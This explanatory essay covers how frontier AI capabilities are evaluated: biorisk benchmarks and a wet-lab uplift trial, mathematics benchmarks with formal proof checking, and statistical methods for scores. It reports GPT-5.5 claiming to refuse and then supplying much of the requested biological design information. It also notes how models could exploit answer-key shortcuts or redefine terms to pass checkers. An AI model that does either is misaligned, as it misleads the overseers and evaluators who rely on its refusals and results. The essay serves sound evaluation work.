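Refusals make models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If a model answers ten questions out of a hundred and gets eight right, it scores 80% with refusals excluded and 8% with refusals counted as wrong. Neither score is a good estimate of the model's knowledge, because the ten questions may have been unusually easy. This is one reason SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety training or filters.

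A model can say it won't help and then help anyway. SecureBio also had GPT-5.5 use biological design software, and the model often said it couldn't help, suggested a safer alternative, and then gave information that met many of the original task's requirements. In one task, every run included a refusal, yet some still earned marks. Software that searched for the words "I can't help" would have counted these runs as successes for the safeguards, so somebody who understands the biology has to read the rest of the response.

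Three SecureBio staff with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours questioning the GPT-5.5 versions in open-ended conversations. One conversation drew on unpublished research, which the model could not have found in its training data. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those the scientists had gone on to do. Only a working scientist can set a test like this, and each study can be used only until it is published.

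The experts also found mistakes that a beginner might never have noticed. The model sometimes misread a paper and defended its false conclusion until someone pointed out the error.

The three experts also found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms while holding back practical details. They thought this would probably limit its help to novices, though an experienced scientist could still use it to choose a research direction or identify the most important obstacles. This is a careful judgement by qualified people, but there were only three of them and no comparison group. The model's refusals also made it difficult to explore its knowledge in two of the experts' specialities, and SecureBio did not systematically try to get around the safeguards.

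Harder questions can still distinguish between models that outperform experts. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, estimated how much individual benchmark tasks reveal about differences between models. Many tasks are no longer informative, but some still distinguish strong models from weaker ones, and recent progress has been concentrated in difficult tasks that the team thinks are relevant to real risks. Evaluators could save effort by dropping the uninformative tasks, though someone would still have to establish whether the difficult ones are relevant.

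### Eight weeks at the bench

One group of novices in Active Site's trial could use o3, the model that had outscored 94% of virologists, and another group had only the internet. If a model that answers expert questions well could help beginners equally well, the group with AI should have done far better.

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus modified to carry a gene for a fluorescent protein, and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence, which were keeping the cells alive, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

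Four of the 77 people with AI managed this, and so did five of the 76 without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues also reported several more sensitive measures:

| Outcome | Models plus internet | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
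| Succeeded at cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The range for the core sequence is very wide. In the internet group, 6.6% of novices succeeded, and the range implies that anywhere from under 2% to about 17% would succeed with AI. Based on these data, the models could be a serious distraction or could more than double the success rate.

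The pooled estimate draws more information from the same participants by combining all five tasks in one statistical model, which allows for differences in difficulty and in participants' ability. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and about a one in seven chance that AI makes no difference or makes success less likely. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result is weaker evidence than one from an analysis planned in advance.

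The trial therefore neither shows uplift nor rules it out entirely, but it can rule out some amounts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that researchers decide beforehand what size of effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and then test whether the data exclude it. These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone who would worry only about a fivefold increase, at least for novices using models from mid-2025, but not for anyone who thinks a doubling would be dangerous.

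Biologists on the team also broke the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. These results suggest that models helped people get started, which could matter if a real attacker had a year instead of eight weeks. But participants could choose which tasks to work on, and some tasks became available only after others, so it is hard to say how much AI helped with any one task.

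### Why good answers didn't make good novices

Benchmark questions come from experts who know what information is relevant and which words to use. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to ask the right question or notice a wrong answer. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day per person, but those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling a flask is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

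More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, even without a mentor, but assembling DNA was much harder. Participants had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Those are mistakes of knowledge and reasoning, so the results don't fit the simple view that the main obstacle is manual skill, which AI can't supply.

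Newer models avoid some of the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial records, but that is not the same as testing those models with 77 beginners.

### Why there are so few trials

The trial cost $1.9 million. In METR's lessons from the trial, a researcher who helped run it argues that money is not the main obstacle. He puts the cost of the VCT at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, at $2.9 million. A large trial can therefore be cheaper than a benchmark, although reusing the benchmark on the next model costs much less.

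People and time are scarcer. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, and recruit participants who could spend eight weeks in a laboratory. According to the METR post, good operations staff, who organise this work, are especially hard to find.

A trial also can't fit into a normal release schedule. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, while Active Site's participants needed eight weeks. AI companies released four new frontier models during those eight weeks.

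METR's post proposes running trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. Most of the costs are fixed, so one trial could test several models. This schedule would work reasonably well for a model that a developer controls, because the developer can strengthen safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It would work much less well for open-weight models, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

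The post recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they can take months to develop. It also recommends starting studies of whether AI helps teams of experts. These studies will be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for research nobody has done before.

By late November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a large laboratory trial using models from 2026, though Active Site plans follow-up trials. In a 2026 Anthropic study, 33 biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols. Those with access to AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet, but none of the protocols was fully viable. The study is evidence that AI helps experts write better protocols, but the experts did not have to carry them out.

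### How much question sets can tell

Ho and Berg argued in 2025 that developers' tests could not provide strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons. In their view, a model that does badly on a good question set probably isn't much help to an attacker, but a high score is ambiguous because a benchmark leaves out so much of the real work.

Ho and Berg take two sceptical objections seriously. Making a weapon requires physical skill that people learn only by practice and a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and written questions test neither. Ho and Berg don't find these objections decisive, since many people already have access to laboratories and virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles.

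They also complain that outsiders often can't tell what a test measured. In one study, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of the internet-only group. That group scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, and Anthropic did not explain how anyone could score that high. Ho and Berg could not find anything that four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published about biological risk tests.

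Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, since the tests could neither establish the danger nor rule it out. The logic seems right to me, but it means the protections rested more on caution than on measurement.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers this kind of criticism, without naming Ho and Berg. It accepts that laboratory trials are better evidence than question sets, but ranks question sets above theoretical arguments. Drug researchers make a similar compromise when they test a compound on cells before giving it to patients. SecureBio argues that critics who dismiss question sets altogether are asking for evidence that the field can't afford or produce fast enough.

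Both sides agree that a bad score is more informative than a good one and that more laboratory work is necessary. But SecureBio's argument worked best when models did badly, because a question set could then help to rule out a danger, as long as the evaluators had done enough to get the model's best performance. GPT-5.5 now outscores every virologist who took the VCT, so the VCT can't help to rule out danger from the strongest models.

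SecureBio has a more promising proposal, which it calls "correlates of uplift". Biologists would go through the records of a laboratory trial, find where a model misled someone or helped them out of difficulty, and write questions about the same problems. If scores on those questions correlated with laboratory results, evaluators could use them to estimate a new model's uplift within days. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly suggests an equation that predicts uplift from a weighted combination of benchmark scores.

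To estimate those weights, researchers need several trials with models of different ability. They have one large trial, and its success rates were too low to measure uplift precisely, so for now the weights would be guesses. A few more trials would make existing question sets considerably more useful, which is a good argument for METR's six-monthly schedule.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't judge any of this evidence unless developers report how they got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers developers a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the questions and grading, the elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline and the interpretation.

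Some criteria are basic, such as giving the number of questions and the exact version of the model. Others require more thought. Developers should state what score would indicate a dangerous capability, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether anyone involved disagreed about how to interpret the results. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, developers can show it to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and publish that organisation's statement.

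Reed and colleagues used STREAM in October 2025 to compare reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No company gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

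Other omissions varied by company. Google gave no human scores, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models but not how it compared with a biologist. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the VCT but left out the confidence intervals that Google provided. Anthropic also used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no examples, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

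These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and they came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring an agreed standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped to create STREAM, which gives them an interest in showing that it is useful, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor one. A biologist would still have to read the description and recognise that the test was poor. Even so, a small disclosure can prevent a serious misreading. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, states that its VCT result covers only text questions and excludes the 172 that need an image. It gives the total as 279, whereas SecureBio counted 322 in April. Without those details, a reader might compare Beam's score with GPT-5.5's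 52% and attribute the difference to knowledge of virology.

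## Mathematicians: writing hard problems and checking the answers

When a mathematics question has one exact answer, such as a whole number, a computer can instantly compare a response with the answer key. This makes mathematics seem much easier to mark than biology, but a mathematician still has to check that the question has only one answer, that the key is right, and that no one could reach the answer without doing the mathematics. If the task is to write a proof, someone also has to check that every step follows.

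Question writers can easily miss shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without solving the problem. Suppose you put some points around a circle and join every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same place. With two, three, four and five points, the lines divide the circle into 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A model asked about five points could notice the doubling and answer correctly using a false rule, since six points give 31 regions, not 32. A question about 20 points would catch the mistake, because the right answer is 5,036 and doubling gives 524,288. A mathematician who knew the problem would ask about 20 points, and would also know that a model might remember the formula from textbooks.

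### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

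The format makes lucky guesses unlikely. There are no options to choose from, and the model has to submit a short program that returns the exact answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer gets one point, a wrong one gets none, and the reasoning isn't graded. The model can run its own code while it works, so it could still earn a point by calculating small cases and extrapolating. Problem writers have to choose problems where that method fails. Like SecureBio, Epoch keeps most of its problems private, and has published only 12.

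Hard problems don't help if the answer key is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. On 12 June it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

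The original experts had therefore missed errors in more than two in five problems, an even higher share than the audit of chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam found. Such errors are easy to miss because a reviewer who wants to be sure of an answer has to solve the problem, which can take days.

AI makes searching for errors much easier, but an AI reviewer may miss an error if it makes the same mistake as the problem's writer. The final figure of 42% was higher than the share first flagged, so later checking seems to have found more errors.

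If the answer key was wrong for all 19 of the faulty Tier 4 problems, a mathematician who solved everything correctly would have scored only 62%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the correction, reports that all scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. That suggests the errors mostly made the models look weaker than they were and did little to obscure which was best. Comparable before-and-after figures for a single model are hard to find, so it is unclear how much scores changed.

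Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 in June with 88%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for some caution about Astra's score. But Anthropic had no such access, and its model had already solved most of the tier. Even if access raised Astra's score, Tier 4 is now too easy to separate the strongest models, as are AISI's longest cyber tasks.

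### Problems nobody has solved

Evaluators can avoid running out of prepared problems by using unsolved ones. A model cannot have memorised the solution to one of these, and a solution would be valuable in itself, but evaluators have no answer key to check it against.

Epoch's Open Problems benchmark asks for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a polynomial with certain properties. Each problem needs its own checking program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on the benchmark lists payments to mathematicians as the main cost, because the problems and programs take so much work. In July 2026 Epoch still had to remove two problems because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. A solution enters the headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

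Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so they don't fit this format. The First Proof project has experts referee written proofs instead. It uses ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could judge novelty and citations as well as correctness, but people have to repeat the reviewing for every new system.

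A third way is to require a *formal proof*, which spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. The most widely discussed such language is Lean. Formal proofs let evaluators set general statements as problems without asking a referee to read every proof.

### The 68 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues them, and 652 were still open in August 2026. He has criticised the use of this catalogue to measure AI progress. The problems vary hugely in difficulty, and many that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

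*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to fix this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. For each one, a solution by a human had to be worthy of a high-level journal and of interest to many people in the field. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective". For example, seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. A single new idea could conceivably solve all seven.

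Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

One of the five was a problem Erdős had worked on since 1931. Every selection of members from the set {1, 2, 4, 8} has a different sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be in a set of *n* positive whole numbers with this property. For the powers of two, the largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and he conjectured that it must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ for every such set. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small a fraction you choose, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. In the benchmark run the disproof cost $405,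 so it didn't count towards the score.

The computer had checked the proof, but Bloom still had to work out what it meant. He found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" the solutions. Astra also disproved another conjecture six times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, but deciding whether two proofs are the same is subjective.

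### What the computer checks

Epoch checks submissions with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Epoch supplies the conjecture written in Lean, and the model supplies a proof of it or of its negation. Comparator accepts the submission only if it proves exactly the supplied conjecture or its negation, it uses only Lean's standard axioms, and Lean's core program verifies every step. A model can't succeed by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or by leaving a placeholder in place of a difficult step.

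However, Comparator can't check whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, a model can correctly disprove the Lean statement in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, without settling the conjecture itself.

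People therefore have to review the statements even if they don't review the proofs. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each one faithfully represented the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain, since Epoch's staff are not Lean experts, and that Epoch was seeking further expert review.

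Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. In an earlier project, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem that used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. A proof checker can't show which meaning Erdős intended.

Formal proofs can also take an enormous amount of work. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had added to Lean's library. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes the formal version, so Epoch's scores may understate models' mathematical ability.

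### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced formal versions in Lean of "many" of the proofs and promised to add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. For the rest, readers have only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors.

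The first errors were found within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more to repair proofs and correct claims.

The clearest successes are among the Erdős problems, because Bloom had chosen them and checked the AI-written statements before OpenAI's release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, and credited OpenAI's release with many of them. When the manuscripts came out, mathematicians had not confirmed some of the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. By late November, nobody appeared to have published a count of how many of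 the 372 families had proved correct.

Partial reviews are mixed. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also quotes a mathematician who called some of the texts AI slop, and another who thought the papers he had read cited other people's work better than before.

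Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI has said it posed about 4,000, which is more than companies usually disclose, but a total doesn't show which kinds of mathematics the model failed at. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself. If so, a high success rate would be less impressive, since a model might favour questions it can answer. Bloom's list avoids this problem because he chose the questions before anyone ran the models.

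### When the proof and the paper differ

Even a formal proof of the right statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians still have to check the proof in the paper.

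A formal check also doesn't establish who had an idea first. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean would accept such a proof because it checks only whether the proof is valid.

Expert attention is therefore the scarce resource. If two referees read each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, mathematicians would have to write 1,438 reviews. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This seems sensible, because reviewers could then have first checked whether the statements were right and the results new, and left the unchecked arguments for later.

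OpenAI handled another major claim differently in late October, when it said its model had proved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists checks it. This spares other experts from reading a proof that may be wrong, but also prevents them from finding a mistake the committee misses.

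## Statisticians: what a score can and cannot support

Even if every task is realistic and every answer in the key is right, a model's score depends partly on luck. The model might have done better on a different set of questions, and it might have answered the same questions differently if asked again. Statisticians work out how much this luck could have changed the score, and therefore which claims the score can support.

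### Accuracy on which questions?

Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly. A statistician would first ask what the *estimand* is, meaning the exact quantity to be estimated. The 70% could be an estimate of the model's accuracy on these 200 questions or on all questions of the same kind.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first quantity *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalised accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3 in February 2026.

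If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because a different set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder for it.

A model's answers often vary from run to run, so its benchmark accuracy is uncertain. Evaluators can reduce that uncertainty by running the same questions again, but this can't show how the model would do on different questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

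The right estimand depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether an update has worsened its chatbot's answers to a fixed list of requests needs only benchmark accuracy. Supporting the claim that a model can troubleshoot virology experiments requires generalised accuracy, since a real user won't ask exactly the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test.

An attacker who can try five times, and easily recognise success, cares about the chance of succeeding at least once, which evaluators call *pass@5*. Two models with the same average accuracy of 30% can differ widely on this measure. A model with a 30% chance of success on every task would succeed at least once in five attempts on 83% of tasks, while one that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the others would stay at 30%.

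*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that evaluators should run each task several times to see whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. If it always fails the same tasks, users can learn not to give it those tasks. The researchers ran 14 leading models five times on each task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

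Repeated runs are expensive, but evaluators may not need many. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that a statistical model using five trials per task gave estimates close to those from 80 trials.

### The margin of error

The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if evaluators drew a new set of questions each time. For a test with right-or-wrong answers, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

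where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 70% correct out of 200, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, which is about 6.4 points. The model's generalised accuracy is therefore probably somewhere between 64% and 76%. Because of the square root, an evaluator who wanted to halve this margin would need 800 questions.

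The formula treats each question as a separate piece of evidence, but questions often come in groups. Ten of them might be about the same laboratory protocol, and a model that misunderstands the protocol might get most of them wrong. Survey statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions per source, and r is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. If r is 0, sharing a source makes no difference. If r is 1, the model gets either every question from a source right or every one wrong.

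The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. If the 200 questions come from 20 sources, with 10 questions each and a correlation of 0.2 between questions from the same source, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The margin of error grows from 6.4 points to about 10.6, and the test is only as informative as one with about 71 unrelated questions.

### More sources or more questions

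An evaluator with a margin of 10.6 points might be tempted to write more questions about the same 20 sources. That would help surprisingly little, as the same formulas show:

| Sources | Questions per source | Total questions | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 9.8 |

Even unlimited questions about those 20 sources would leave a margin of 9.0 points. The evaluator would do better to keep to 200 questions and spread them over 40 sources.

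Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this kind of calculation against real results. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many versions of each school mathematics problem, generated from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. With only 10 templates, a ten-point gap between two models could easily be noise.

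On the concentrated tests, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the model's score on the full set of problems only 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The correlation can be much lower. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu estimated the correlation within a project at only 0.037. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random from the whole benchmark, a much smaller loss than with the templates.

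Evaluators therefore need to estimate the correlation, but a concentrated test may not contain enough information to do so. When all 40 tasks came from one project, a common method that resamples whole projects produced intervals that never contained the right score, because data from one project can't show how much projects differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from the published results of earlier systems, and results from three systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

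That solution requires nothing extra when earlier results exist, but the correlation varies from one AI system to another. The GSM-Symbolic results also come from one small model. Qiu's correction worked much less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so evaluators can't safely use it for every kind of score.

### Ten attempts

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. The 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60% for the first version and from about 31% to 83% for the later one.

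*Fisher's exact test* is a standard way to compare such small counts. Given nine successes across all 20 attempts, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally good versions. This would happen about 37% of the time (p = 0.37), so the results are weak evidence of an improvement.

This doesn't mean there is a 37% probability that the versions are equally good. A simple Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives about a 90% probability that the later version is better. It would be reasonable to bet on the later version, but not to announce that it succeeds twice as often. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

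More attempts also wouldn't support a claim about corporate networks in general, because all 20 were on the same simulated network, like 20 questions from a single source.

The intervals of 11% to 60% and 31% to 83% are *Wilson intervals*, which statisticians calculate as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The idea is simpler than the formula. For each possible true success rate, the statistician asks whether the observed result would be surprising. The interval contains the rates for which it would not.

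The more familiar method takes the observed score and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. With only ten results, that approximation can be poor. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the method gives an interval from about −9% to 29%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

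The problem is worse when a model fails all ten attempts. The standard error is then √(0 × 1/10) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 28%. In a test for a dangerous capability, anyone who relied on the first interval would wrongly conclude that ten failures had ruled out the danger.

The normal approximation also fails in less obvious ways. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of evaluation results for which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals were much more accurate. Fisher's exact test, by contrast, tends to be too cautious with small samples.

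Bowyer and colleagues accept that the familiar method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They argue that evaluators should switch anyway, because it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough and the better methods are just as easy to use. The advice is especially relevant to tests written by specialists, which tend to be small because each question is expensive.

Evaluators can also get more from a small test by comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A gets 140 out of 200 questions right and model B gets 150. If B answers correctly every question A does, plus ten more, it is very probably better. But if B alone is right on 50 questions and A alone on 40, the difference could easily be luck. The total scores are the same in both cases, so evaluators should publish results for individual questions if they can do so safely.

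### Estimating generalised accuracy

Keller and colleagues show how to estimate generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM). Despite its name, a GLMM is a set of equations fitted to the results, and has nothing to do with language models. A simple one for a benchmark is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = aⱼ − dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The terms mean the following:

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that AI model j answers question i correctly.
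- logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). It converts a probability, which has to lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value.
- aⱼ is the ability of AI model j.
- dᵢ is the difficulty of question i.
- σ² is the variance of the difficulties. A larger value means that the questions differ more in difficulty.

The GLMM is "mixed" because it has two kinds of effect. The abilities are *fixed effects*, since the evaluators want to know about these particular AI models. The difficulties are *random effects*, because the evaluators treat the questions as draws from a larger population whose difficulty is normally distributed.

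For example, an AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0). Its chance is 95% if d = −2 and 27% if d = 2. If all questions were of these three difficulties, in equal numbers, the model's generalised accuracy would be the average of the three figures, or 65%. Statistical software does the same averaging over the whole normal curve.

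Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties are normally distributed. The simple equation above also assumes that the relative difficulty of questions is the same for every model, which may be wrong if one developer has trained its model heavily on chemistry. There are at least some ways to check the assumptions of a GLMM.

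The choice of statistical method can greatly affect how strong a result looks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers. The difference in factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewers was only just significant when the researchers compared averages for each paper (p = 0.046). A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) fitted to individual review comments gave p < 0.001. The study attributes this to the GLMM's greater statistical power, which is plausible, but readers benefit from seeing both results.

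A GLMM can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. NIST reports that the models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. To get a more precise score on the table problems, an evaluator would therefore gain more from writing new questions than from repeating the old ones.

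On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged the difficulty.

According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, mixed models are the standard way to analyse grouped data, and defence testers use them to allow for differences between days, so that their conclusions can apply beyond the few days on which they tested. Few AI evaluators use these models, which is a good reason to hire statisticians, who already know them.

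### Attempts within tasks

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's software for analysing results with several layers, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. The software fits Bayesian versions of these mixed models and uses *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, especially when the group has little data. For example, if a category has only two tasks and a model solves both, but it solves half of the tasks in similar categories, its estimated success rate in the first category will be between 50% and 100%.

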